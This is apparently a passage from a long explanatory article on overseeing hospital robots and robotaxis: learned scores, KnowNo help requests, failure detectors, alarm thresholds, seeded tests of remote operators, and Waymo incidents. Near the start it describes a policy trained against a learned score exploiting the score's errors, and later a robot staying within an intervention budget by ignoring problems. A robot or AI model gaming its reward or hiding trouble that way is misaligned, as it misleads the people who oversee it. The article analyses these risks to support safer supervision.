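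Optimising a policy against a learned score also risks selecting for the score's errors. Suppose engineers try 100 versions of a policy that people would all rate 0.60 on SN26's slider. If the learned score's error for each version has a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest-scoring version will get about 0.73 on average. The apparent improvement, equivalent to half a point on a five-point scale, comes entirely from picking the version with the largest positive error. Training can make this worse, because it tries far more than 100 variations and may find kinds of movement that the raters never saw.

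Engineers already train on scores like these. *HALO* (2025) describes a reward model built from people's answers to yes-or-no questions about a robot's view, such as whether it can turn left. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) uses Zhang and colleagues' data to change a robot's behaviour when a person seems to find it incompetent, and *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) applies the idea to a real robot.

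The name of a score can also be misleading. *SPLC* (2026) trains a policy on "social preferences", but it generates them with a program to avoid the cost of human labels. The program compares stretches of movement by safety and progress towards the goal, in a fixed order of priority. A policy that scores well satisfies the researchers' ranking, which other people may not share.

### Using the scores alongside people

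Before the hospital relies on a score, it should collect ratings from participants in a few hundred of its own encounters and compare them with the score. It should repeat the comparison without collisions and failed trips, since those can make a poor metric look good. It should also check the results separately for wheelchair users and other groups.

The score can then help reviewers choose which recordings to watch. Suppose participants rated 40 of 400 encounters as poor. If the 80 encounters with the lowest scores include 30 of those 40, reviewers could find three-quarters of the poor encounters by watching a fifth of the recordings. The other ten would be among the 320 recordings they didn't watch, so the hospital still needs its random audit. It should also never dismiss a complaint or a report of contact because the encounter scored well.

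Engineers can also use the score to narrow ten versions of a policy to two or three. The hospital should then choose among those by running a blinded comparison with new participants, and it should decide beforehand to follow the participants' ratings if they differ from the score.

The hospital should recheck the score after every substantial change to the policy and before using it in a new building. It should compare the average human rating with the average score for each policy, because a correlation isn't enough. For example, people might rate both the old and new policies 0.60 on average, while the metric gives them 0.60 and 0.70. The metric might still rank each policy's own runs correctly, so its correlation within each policy could be high, but the new policy would score higher even though people rated both equally.

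Engineers who train a policy on one score should evaluate it with a different one, and tell the hospital which score they used for training. A second metric built from the same ratings may share the first one's errors, so it can't replace new human ratings. If the training score keeps rising while participants' ratings stay flat, engineers should stop using that score and ask people to rate the policy's latest runs, starting with the ones that scored highest.

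## Deciding when a robot should ask for help

Reviews, ratings and learned scores come after an encounter. To prevent a bad encounter, someone has to step in while the robot is running. Either a person notices the problem and intervenes, or the robot's software detects that something may be wrong and requests help.

### Who starts the intervention

A person who has to notice problems herself must watch the robot all the time. Robots are sometimes trained this way. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes an expert supervising the learning robot and correcting it when it gets into a dangerous or repetitive state. If a hospital robot needs five minutes of help in an eight-hour shift, the hospital still pays someone to watch it for all eight hours. But the supervisor can catch mistakes that the robot's software cannot detect.

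If the operator relies on the robot to ask for help, she can do other work or support several robots, but she hears only about problems that the software detects. For example, the robot that mistook a walking frame for furniture would not have asked for help.

Frequent requests for help add to the operator's workload, while late ones can lead to long delays or irreversible failures, as Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*. They trained a robot to ask only when past experience suggested that an intervention would be useful. In a user study, this reduced unnecessary alerts and helped novices without making experts perform worse.

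A hospital can let the robot request help and also let anyone nearby stop it. The hospital should record whether the robot or a person started each intervention. If the robot asks for help less often after an update and people stop it more often, its software has probably become worse at recognising trouble.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Having a robot ask for help whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 80%, is unreliable because software that reports 80% confidence may be right only 60% of the time. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the level from the software's past performance, so the reported confidence doesn't have to be accurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply it to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo.

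In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo handles this in four steps:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The program discards every option whose confidence is below a threshold.
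4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

The threshold comes from calibration cases, which are earlier situations where a person has marked the correct option. For each case, the program calculates a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option, so a high score means that the model gave the right answer little support. It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For N cases and an error target of ε, it picks the score at this position, rounded up:

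(N + 1) × (1 − ε)

With 400 cases and a 5% target, the program rounds 401 × 0.95 = 380.95 up to 381 and picks the 381st smallest score. If that score is 0.88, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. Suppose the model gives the metal bowl 0.48, the plastic bowl 0.41 and everything else less than 0.12. The robot then keeps both bowls as options and asks which one to use.

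The method works because a new case of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 400 old ones. Its score has 401 possible positions, and the correct option is kept in 381 of them, or 95%. A robot with a poor model can still meet the target, but it will keep more options and ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main language model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained, requests for help rose from 67% to 86% of cases. The plans were still correct 87% of the time, above the target of 85%.

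The calculation assumes that people always answer correctly. If the robot asks in 20% of cases and the person errs in 2% of those, human mistakes add at most 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4%, bringing the total error to at most about 5.4%. The hospital has to measure how often operators actually err.

The 5% includes two kinds of failure, which the hospital should count separately because their consequences are very different. If several options survive and all are wrong, the robot asks for help, and a careful person can reject them all and halt it. If only one option survives and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking anyone, as when it puts the metal bowl in the microwave.

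### What the error target doesn't guarantee

The 95% is an average over all the sets of 400 cases that the hospital might have collected, so its own set may give a lower rate. About one set in a hundred would give a true error rate of nearly 8% or more. Ren and colleagues allow for this with a stricter threshold. With 400 cases, using the 390th smallest score instead of the 381st gives 99% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 5%.

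A much lower target error rate requires more calibration cases. If the hospital wanted an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula would require the 401st smallest of 400 scores, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option and ask for help every time. It would need at least 999 calibration cases to avoid this. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 single decisions, so labelling that many is practical for simple choices.

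Errors also build up over a task. If a delivery involves ten decisions, each with an independent 5% chance of error, about 40% of deliveries will include at least one mistake. KnowNo can treat the whole sequence as one case, scored by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. The 5% target then applies to the whole delivery, though the robot will probably ask for help more often.

All of this assumes that new cases and calibration cases are independent draws from the same range of situations. Edge cases break this assumption in practice. A situation that occurs once in 1,000 decisions has a 67% chance of being missing from a random calibration set of 400, and one that first arose after calibration, such as a new kind of bed, will always be missing.

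Even when the assumption holds, a robot can meet the target while failing every edge case. Suppose 1% of its decisions involve edge cases and it gets all of them wrong, but it gets only 4% of ordinary decisions wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 4% = 4.96%. The hospital should therefore use cases from its reviews to calculate a separate error rate for the situations it worries about most. It should also recalibrate when the building, the robot's tasks or the policy changes.

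KnowNo's guarantee also covers only the choice of plan. Ren and colleagues assume that the text given to the language model describes every relevant object and that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. If a hospital robot fails to detect a patient lying on the floor, the text omits the patient, and the first assumption is already false before the language model chooses a plan.

Asking a person to choose is also useless if every option is bad. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses conformal prediction to distinguish ambiguous instructions from tasks the policy can't do. The robot asks the user what she meant in the first case and asks for retraining in the second.

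### How often robots ask and how much it helps

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, some of which it hadn't been told. The other handled objects in an office kitchen.

| Test | Trials in which the robot asked | Success without help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, several decisions per trial | 92% | 38% | 74% |
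| Kitchen tasks, one decision per trial | 67% | 51% | 76% |

Help raised success considerably, but the robots asked for it often. In the kitchen, 67 requests per 100 tasks led to about 25 extra successes. At least 42 of those requests made no difference, either because the robot would have chosen correctly anyway or because it failed to carry out the plan. Its plans were correct 87% of the time, but it completed 76% of the tasks.

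These requests came from deliberately ambiguous instructions, so a robot doing routine errands would probably ask for help less often. The researchers also assumed that people gave faithful answers, and they simulated the person whose preferences the sorting robot had to follow.

Some of the benefit of asking could come from having an expert do part of the work. A fair test compares the robot with one that asks equally often but at random moments. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) made this comparison with robot arms run by vision-language-action models, which are learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. With the same amount of help, the success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower when the robot asked at random. The selective method reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings, and in the other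 it reached 78.9% against a target of 80%. It asked most often on the set of long tasks, where success was lowest.

### Detecting failures while a learned policy runs

KnowNo works when a robot chooses among a few steps that can be described in words. A learned policy for a robot arm produces a stream of small movements instead, so there may be no list of options to show a person. Engineers can add a failure detector, a program that turns signals from the policy into a running score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

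| Detector | Main signals | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect (2025) | How unusual the camera images and the robot's position are | Successful runs only |
| SAFE (2025) | Patterns inside the policy's neural network | Successful and failed runs |
| VLA-FAIL (2026) | How unusual those internal patterns are, and whether successive plans agree | The policy's training data, with no failures |

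*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which is designed to avoid collecting examples of failure because a robot can fail at even a simple task in many ways. Its best scoring method uses a neural network trained to convert ordinary observations into random noise with a known distribution. An unfamiliar observation usually ends up far from that distribution and gets a high score.

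They tested it on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Both figures are probably optimistic because they use whichever version of the score did best in each test, while an engineer has to choose one version beforehand.

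The detector did worse in unfamiliar conditions. The researchers gave the real robot a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, or a green towel when it had trained with white and grey ones. With a threshold calibrated under ordinary conditions, the detector flagged most runs as failures, and in some tests it flagged almost every successful run. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should have been flagged. They got better results by recalibrating with successful runs in the new conditions, but a hospital can't do that for an event it hasn't foreseen.

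*SAFE* (2025) tackles a related problem, detecting failures on tasks that were not in the detector's training data. It trains a small neural network on the policy's internal signals, using runs labelled as successes or failures. The main measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On unseen simulated tasks, the better version of SAFE averaged 78%. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, three of them held back for testing, no detector in the comparison exceeded 64% on the unseen tasks. A hospital that gives its robot new errands should expect performance closer to the real arm's result.

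One of the simulators used in SAFE ended successful runs early and let failed ones continue to the time limit, so a program that only counted seconds would have looked like a perfect failure detector. The researchers removed this advantage by comparing scores at the same moment in every run of a task. Anyone judging a detector should check for such shortcuts.

Simple measures of a policy's uncertainty about its next output did little better than guessing on SAFE's simulated tasks. *INSIGHT* (2025) instead trains a small model to recognise patterns in that uncertainty over time, using an expert's labels of when the robot needed help.

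*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals to detect when a robot's policy is failing. The first measures how far the policy's internal patterns are from those in its training data. The second compares successive plans, which overlap because these policies plan further ahead than they act. A robot might plan 50 small movements, carry out the first 20 and then make a new plan. The 30 unused movements should roughly match the start of the new plan, and if they keep disagreeing, the policy is probably failing. An alarm goes off when either signal crosses its threshold.

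The researchers tested two policies on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each combination. Average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are real failures averaged over different thresholds, ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. Random guessing would score the same as the failure rate, so a high value is less impressive if the robot usually fails. Combining the signals helped on many tasks but not all. In one kitchen test, the planning signal alone reached 0.99 and the combination 0.74, probably because the combined detector also raises the weaker signal's false alarms.

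VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that stops confidently in the wrong place or smoothly carries out the wrong instruction. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on it alone for safety when robots work around people.

### How early the alarms come

On average, FAIL-Detect's best versions raised the alarm before a successful run would have finished. This can save time, but it is a weak standard for safety because a robot can knock over a cup in the first few seconds. In the published examples, the score jumped when the gripper lost its hold on an object or a fold went wrong. In SAFE's examples on the real robot, the alarm similarly came after the arm froze or the object slipped.

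The SAFE researchers also watched recordings of failed runs and marked when each failure began. Some alarms may have come before the marked time, but the comparison is uncertain because it is often hard to tell when a failure begins. A frozen arm may recover, and an arm that keeps missing an object may grasp it on the next attempt.

VLA-FAIL's internal signal tended to come earlier than its planning signal, which needs several disagreements in a row. The whole detector added 1 to 3 milliseconds to each decision. An older method, which compares 256 possible plans at every step, took 1.45 seconds each time in Xu and colleagues' tests and usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have ended.

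An alarm that sounds as a cup slips is too late to save the cup, but it can stop the arm from continuing the task with an empty gripper. When a robot is moving, even a prompt alarm leaves a person little time to respond. If an operator takes ten seconds to look at the screen and answer, a delivery robot moving at 0.9 m/s travels 9 m in that time. Automatic braking therefore has to handle imminent collisions, and the robot should ask for help with problems that can wait.

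### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more failures but interrupts the operator more often. Suppose a hospital's robot arm packs 1,000 meal trays and fails on 50 of them. The hospital tests three thresholds on the detector's recorded scores, and each alarm takes an operator two minutes to handle. These figures are invented, but the middle row uses FAIL-Detect's figure of 76% for both the share of failures caught and the share of successful packs that raise no alarm.

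| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Operator time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 5 | 475 | 17.3 hours |
| Middle | 38 | 12 | 228 | 8.9 hours |
| High | 25 | 25 | 48 | 2.4 hours |

At the middle threshold, only one alarm in seven signals a real failure, because successes are much more common than failures. A detector with 76% balanced accuracy may therefore be more of a burden than it sounds.

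Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 13 more failures but raises 193 more alarms, or about 15 for each extra failure caught. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one raises about 36 more alarms for each extra failure caught. The high threshold is probably good enough if a failure means a spilled pudding, but 36 alarms may be worth accepting if it means a tray with food that the patient is allergic to. The middle threshold has the highest balanced accuracy of the three, but that measure does not account for how serious a failure is.

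FAIL-Detect and SAFE also use conformal prediction to set their thresholds, but their guarantee differs from KnowNo's. They calibrate with successful runs, so a 5% target limits false alarms to about 5% of successful runs but doesn't limit missed failures. In the table, the high threshold meets that target but misses half the failures. The false-alarm rate can also exceed the target on new tasks, as it did on three of SAFE's five benchmarks.

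*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) instead protects the operator's time by limiting the number of interventions to a budget that the user sets. However, a fixed budget can be dangerous. If a ward is unusually crowded and the robot needs help twice as often, it can stay within the budget only by ignoring problems that would normally trigger a request. A hospital should use the budget to plan its thresholds, and give the robot less work when it exceeds the budget.

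Switches between robot and human control add to the burden of alarms because each one interrupts someone. *LazyDAgger* (2021) counted these switches and reduced them by up to 79% compared with an earlier method. Using two thresholds is a simple way to avoid needless switching. The operator takes over when the score rises above the higher threshold, and the robot resumes only after the score has stayed below the lower one for a while. With a single threshold, control would pass back and forth every few seconds whenever the score hovered around it.

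Operators who get mostly false alarms may also start dismissing real ones. The hospital should choose the threshold using some recordings from its own wards, test it on others, and audit a random sample of runs that raised no alarm.

### What the robot should do while it waits

In SAFE's design, an alarm either ends the task or brings in a person who takes control. Neither response is automatically safe. A delivery robot that stops may block a fire door or a bed on its way to surgery, and an arm that lets go may drop something on a patient.

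Each task therefore needs its own waiting behaviour, which engineers should test as carefully as normal driving. A delivery robot should slow down as soon as the detector raises the alarm, then stop at the side of the corridor if it can get there without passing close to anyone. If the alarm concerns its sensors or its position, it should stop where it is, because it can't reliably find a better place. An arm holding a tray should usually keep its grip and stay still. In every case, the robot should go on watching for people and show that it is waiting, so that a nurse doesn't step round it just as it starts to move.

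The robot also needs a rule for when nobody answers, and it should never treat silence as permission to continue. It might alert a second operator after 30 seconds and call someone on the ward after two minutes.

An operator's answer can be out of date by the time it reaches the robot. If the operator confirms that a doorway is clear but the message arrives five seconds late, a patient may have walked into the doorway by then. The robot should check the doorway again before it moves and discard the answer if the scene has changed. Reviewers should count long waits and blocked corridors as part of the robot's behaviour. Otherwise, they could give a good rating to a robot that avoids every collision by constantly asking for help, even though staff have to walk round it.

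### Wording the request

A robot that asks "The doorway looks clear. Continue?" encourages the operator to say yes, just as people tend to agree with statements on a rating form. It should instead show her the live picture and ask "What is in the doorway?", with "nothing", "a person", "an object", "something else" and "I can't tell" as answers. Similarly, a self-driving car behind a stopped school bus should ask what the bus's lights are doing rather than ask the operator to confirm that they are off.

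KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", lets people reject the robot's suggestions. But the program can discard this option too if its confidence in it is low, and the person then sees only the robot's remaining ideas. A hospital should always display "none of these" and "I can't tell". It should also vary the order of the other answers, because people in a hurry may tend to pick the first one, much as a software fault made GPT-3.5 favour D and E. The display should hide which answer the robot prefers until the operator has replied.

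When a robot needs someone to do something, a vague request is a nuisance. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes earlier work by Tellex and colleagues in which a robot chooses the wording most likely to get the listener to take the right action. If there are three carts in the corridor, "Please move the blue linen cart by the lift" is better than "Please move the cart". This works only if the robot has identified the obstacle correctly. If the software can't determine whether the blue shape is a cart or a patient in a wheelchair, the robot should first ask what the shape is.

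## Testing the people who supervise and intervene

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a question to a remote operator in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

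This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. No crash occurred. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, but four others passed the bus before the operator replied, and one more followed the Waymo car past it. The report gives no reason for the wrong answer. The passing traffic may have misled the operator, or the picture may have been poor. The question had two parts, so "No" could have meant "not a school bus" or "no active signals". A habit of saying yes can't explain the error, since "yes" would have kept the car waiting.

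The NTSB doesn't appear to have published any later findings as of November 2026. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so it could end in early 2027.

The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has begun a new inquiry into Waymo. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that it issued a recall in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus turned off its signals. The company had finished updating the software that November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update, so the regulator is examining whether the fix was adequate for 2,895 cars. It has not found that the fix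 failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA opened the inquiry on 6 November 2026 and keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

The Austin incident happened eight weeks after the update. The car stopped and sent a question to an operator, so making it stop more reliably would not have prevented the error. A test of such a system has to include the operators and the questions on their screens.

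### What to measure

Suppose a hospital's operator answers 1,000 requests from robots, and in 20 of them the robot should wait. She tells the robot to go ahead in 4 of those 20 and answers the rest correctly. Her accuracy is 99.6%, but she gave a wrongful permission (an answer that lets the robot do something unsafe) in 20% of the cases where one was possible.

An operator who told every robot to wait would never make a wrongful permission, but no robot would get past a doorway. The hospital therefore needs to count needless holds as well, and to measure more than the answers:

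| Measure | How to calculate or collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers / all requests | Mostly reflects easy requests |
| Wrongful permissions | Unsafe permissions / requests where the robot should have waited | An operator who refuses everything scores zero |
| Needless holds | Refusals / requests where the robot could safely have gone | An operator who permits everything scores zero |
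| Response time | Time from the robot's request until the answer reaches it | An average hides the longest waits |
| Awareness of the scene | Blank the screen during a simulated request and ask who was there and where they were going | The interruption makes the task unlike normal work |
| Workload | Share of the shift spent on requests, plus operators' ratings of their effort | A quiet shift can hide ten frantic minutes |

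The hospital should measure response time from when the robot sends a request. Starting when the operator opens the request leaves out the time the robot spent in the queue. The hospital should also look at speed and errors together, because an operator who answers quickly may be looking less carefully.

The awareness questions can show when an operator's decision was right by luck. An operator may tell a robot to wait because of a linen cart and never notice the patient behind it. Her decision is right, but she might let the robot go as soon as somebody moves the cart. Testers should count "I can't tell" separately, since it is the best answer when something blocks the camera.

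Some of the hardest decisions come after an accident. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, and she reported minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also preliminary, describes how a remote operator called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The girl had already walked to the side of the road. If she had still been lying near the wheels, moving the car could have injured her again, so a test should include scenes in which the operator must find the injured person before moving the robot.

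### Seeded tests with known answers

In live work, an operator's wrong answer may go unnoticed unless something goes badly. A seeded test avoids this problem by placing a recorded situation with a known answer among the operator's ordinary requests.

Airports already test their baggage screeners this way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the Threat Image Projection system, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray picture of a traveller's bag. When the screener spots the item, the system reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

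A hospital could run its own version in four steps:

1. Reviewers choose recorded requests, including some where the robot should wait, and agree on the right answer using all the cameras and logs.
2. The program shows the operator only what she would have seen live, with the same picture quality and delay.
3. It records her answer without sending it to any robot, and withdraws the test if a real request is waiting.
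4. It then tells her that this was a test and whether she was right.

Operators should know that tests take place, but not which requests are tests. The test set should contain ordinary scenes too, or operators will learn that anything odd is a test.

Suppose the operators take 300 tests in which the robot should wait, and never make a wrongful permission. If their true rate of wrongful permissions is p, the chance of this result in n independent tests is:

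(1 − p)^n

If the true rate of wrongful permissions is 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 tests is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The perfect result is therefore still compatible, at 95% confidence, with one wrongful permission per 100 such requests. If the hospital's robots send 20 requests a day where they ought to wait, that would mean one wrongful permission every five days. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests without an error. A single wrongful permission in the 300 tests would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

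A good result for the team also doesn't mean that every member is reliable. If 30 operators took ten tests each, an operator who wrongly permits 20% of dangerous actions would still have an 11% chance of a perfect score.

Collecting the tests also takes time. If the hospital's operators handle 200 requests a day and 1% of them are dangerous tests, collecting 300 dangerous tests takes 150 days. Raising the share to 10% would cut this to 15 days, but the operators would then see danger far more often than in normal work, which changes how well they look for it.

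### Why people miss rare dangers

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a tool in cluttered pictures made of overlapping, see-through photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, people also decided much faster that a picture had no tool, which suggests they gave up the search sooner.

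An operator who does well in a training room, where half the scenes are dangerous, may therefore do much worse on the ward. The exact figures won't apply there, because a doorway with a patient in it looks very different from a pile of transparent photographs. Expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study that slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers.

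Some of these misses could be slips of the hand, since people who press "nothing there" hundreds of times may press it again before they can stop themselves. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews earlier experiments in which letting people correct their answers fixed this problem in easy searches but not in difficult ones. A hospital should give operators a way to withdraw an answer, but it can't rely on this alone.

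The rarity of each kind of danger also matters. Players of an airport-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, an operator who often sees people in doorways might overlook something rarer, such as a patient lying on the floor.

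Researchers have struggled to stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slowing people's answers and adding a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe explain that a second searcher may add little because two people tend to miss the same targets. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on this point as mixed.

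Seeded tests may themselves help operators notice rare events. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either scattered through the task or in one block, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In later experiments, the added displays mainly improved detection of the kind of target that appeared in them most often. Testing operators only with people in doorways may therefore do little to help them notice someone on the floor.

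Chen and Howe were less encouraged by their own experiments. They replaced a second screener with extra test images, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. When the targets looked somewhat like tumours, people found more of them but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with a target from those without one was about the same. With only 13 or 14 people doing the initial searches, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

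More false alarms are a less serious drawback in a hospital corridor, where they usually mean that a robot waits a little longer, than in cancer screening, where they bring frightened patients back for further tests. The hospital may therefore welcome the extra caution even if its operators are no better at spotting danger. It should keep the tests running permanently, because an error rate measured while tests make danger seem common may underestimate errors in the weeks after the tests stop.

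### Losing attention and trusting the robot too much

A remote operator who receives a request can usually study the image for as long as she needs. A safety operator walking behind a robot has to notice brief events, such as a patient starting to step backwards, perhaps after two uneventful hours. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* similarly distinguishes search tasks, in which the image stays in view, from vigilance tasks, which test the ability to keep watching for brief signals. People tend to miss rare items in both, but a safety operator can't take a longer look at an event that has passed.

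In the best-known failure of this kind, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The safety operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

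The operator's conduct was plainly wrong, but a company that relies on someone to watch a machine for hours should expect her attention to wander, and should check whether it does. A hospital can stage harmless faults, such as a robot drifting slowly towards a foam figure, with automatic braking as a backup, and compare how quickly safety operators press stop after ten minutes and after two hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed faults from 10% to 20%, it would need about 200 tests at each of the two times, spread over many people. Until it has that many, changing operators frequently is a sensible precaution.

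Over-trust can affect someone who is paying close attention. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) studied people searching mammograms with computer prompts. People missed fewer tumours when a prompt marked the right place, but missed more and raised more false alarms when it didn't.

The hospital can check for the same effect by giving operators seeded tests with a correct suggestion from the robot, a wrong one or none. Suppose they make wrongful permissions in 10% of dangerous cases without a suggestion, 5% with a correct one and 30% with a wrong one. If the robot's suggestions are wrong in 10% of dangerous cases, the overall rate with suggestions is:

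0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 30% = 7.5%

Showing suggestions therefore helps. But if the robot is wrong in 40% of these cases, the rate rises to 15%, and the operators would do better without the suggestions. The break-even point in this example is a robot error rate of 20%. A robot asks for help mostly when it is unsure, so the hospital should use its error rate on actual requests, not on all its decisions.

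### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Car companies publish little about how they test their operators. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox 14 questions about their remote operators. All seven refused to say how often operators help their cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Without that number, outsiders can't convert an operator's error rate into errors per mile or work out how many operators a fleet needs.

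The companies were more willing to discuss latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the operator. These are their one-way figures in milliseconds:

| Company | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from car to operator, 80 back | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Tesla | – | – |
| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | – |
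| Zoox | – | 333 |

(A dash means that Markey's report gives no figure.)

Markey's report treats the wide range as a safety risk, though the risk depends on the operator's job. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has identified a dangerous level for remote assistance. An operator may need several seconds to understand a scene and choose an answer, so an extra 100 milliseconds on the network matters little. The total wait, including any time in a queue, matters much more, and these figures leave most of it out.

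Latency is a bigger concern at Tesla, which told Markey that its operators can take control and drive a car at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 m during a 300-millisecond delay, and farther while the operator reacts. Tesla didn't disclose its latency.

Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its operators answer specific questions from a car and give advice that its software can reject, but don't drive the car or monitor it continuously. However, some US-based staff could prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, though Waymo says this has happened only in training.

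Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox said that its robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that conflicted with reality. Markey's report argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on such assurances, and the incident does show that a car can accept a wrong answer. This weakness is hard to avoid because a car requests help with a bus's signals when its software can't interpret them confidently, so the software may have no good grounds for rejecting the reply.

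The companies could test this too, by giving a car deliberately wrong answers in simulation or on a closed course and counting how many it rejects. If operators wrongly give permission in 1% of dangerous cases and the car rejects half of those permissions, the combined error rate is 0.5%. The car's rejection rate needs to be measured on cases where operators actually go wrong, because glare or a blocked view may mislead both the operator and the car.

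The companies also differ in the qualifications they require. Waymo is the only one of the seven with operators abroad. About half of its operators work in the Philippines, and they must hold a local driving licence, not an American one. Waymo says it checks all operators' driving records and criminal backgrounds, tests them for drugs, and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition.

The operator in the Austin error was in Michigan, so a missing US licence or a slow connection seems unlikely to have contributed, though Markey's report raises both possibilities. It is still reasonable to require operators to know local traffic law, especially for questions about school buses, because those rules vary from place to place. But a licence doesn't show how often an operator wrongly gives permission while reading a camera feed. Seeded tests would measure that for operators in both countries.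 Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote operators, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Seventy operators for 3,000 cars

Waymo reports that about 70 operators are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That could be plenty or far too few, depending on how often the cars ask and how long each answer takes. The average number of busy operators is:

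cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

If each car makes 2 requests an hour and each takes 30 seconds, on average 50 operators are busy (3,000 × 2 × 30 / 3,600) and 20 are free. If the requests also arrive at random, fewer than 1 in 100 has to wait.

These rates are invented, and 2 requests an hour may be too high. Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week, so if all 3,000 were running day and night, that rate would mean a request about every four miles. The 70 also include staff who respond to collisions and deal with the police, so fewer than 70 may be free for ordinary questions.

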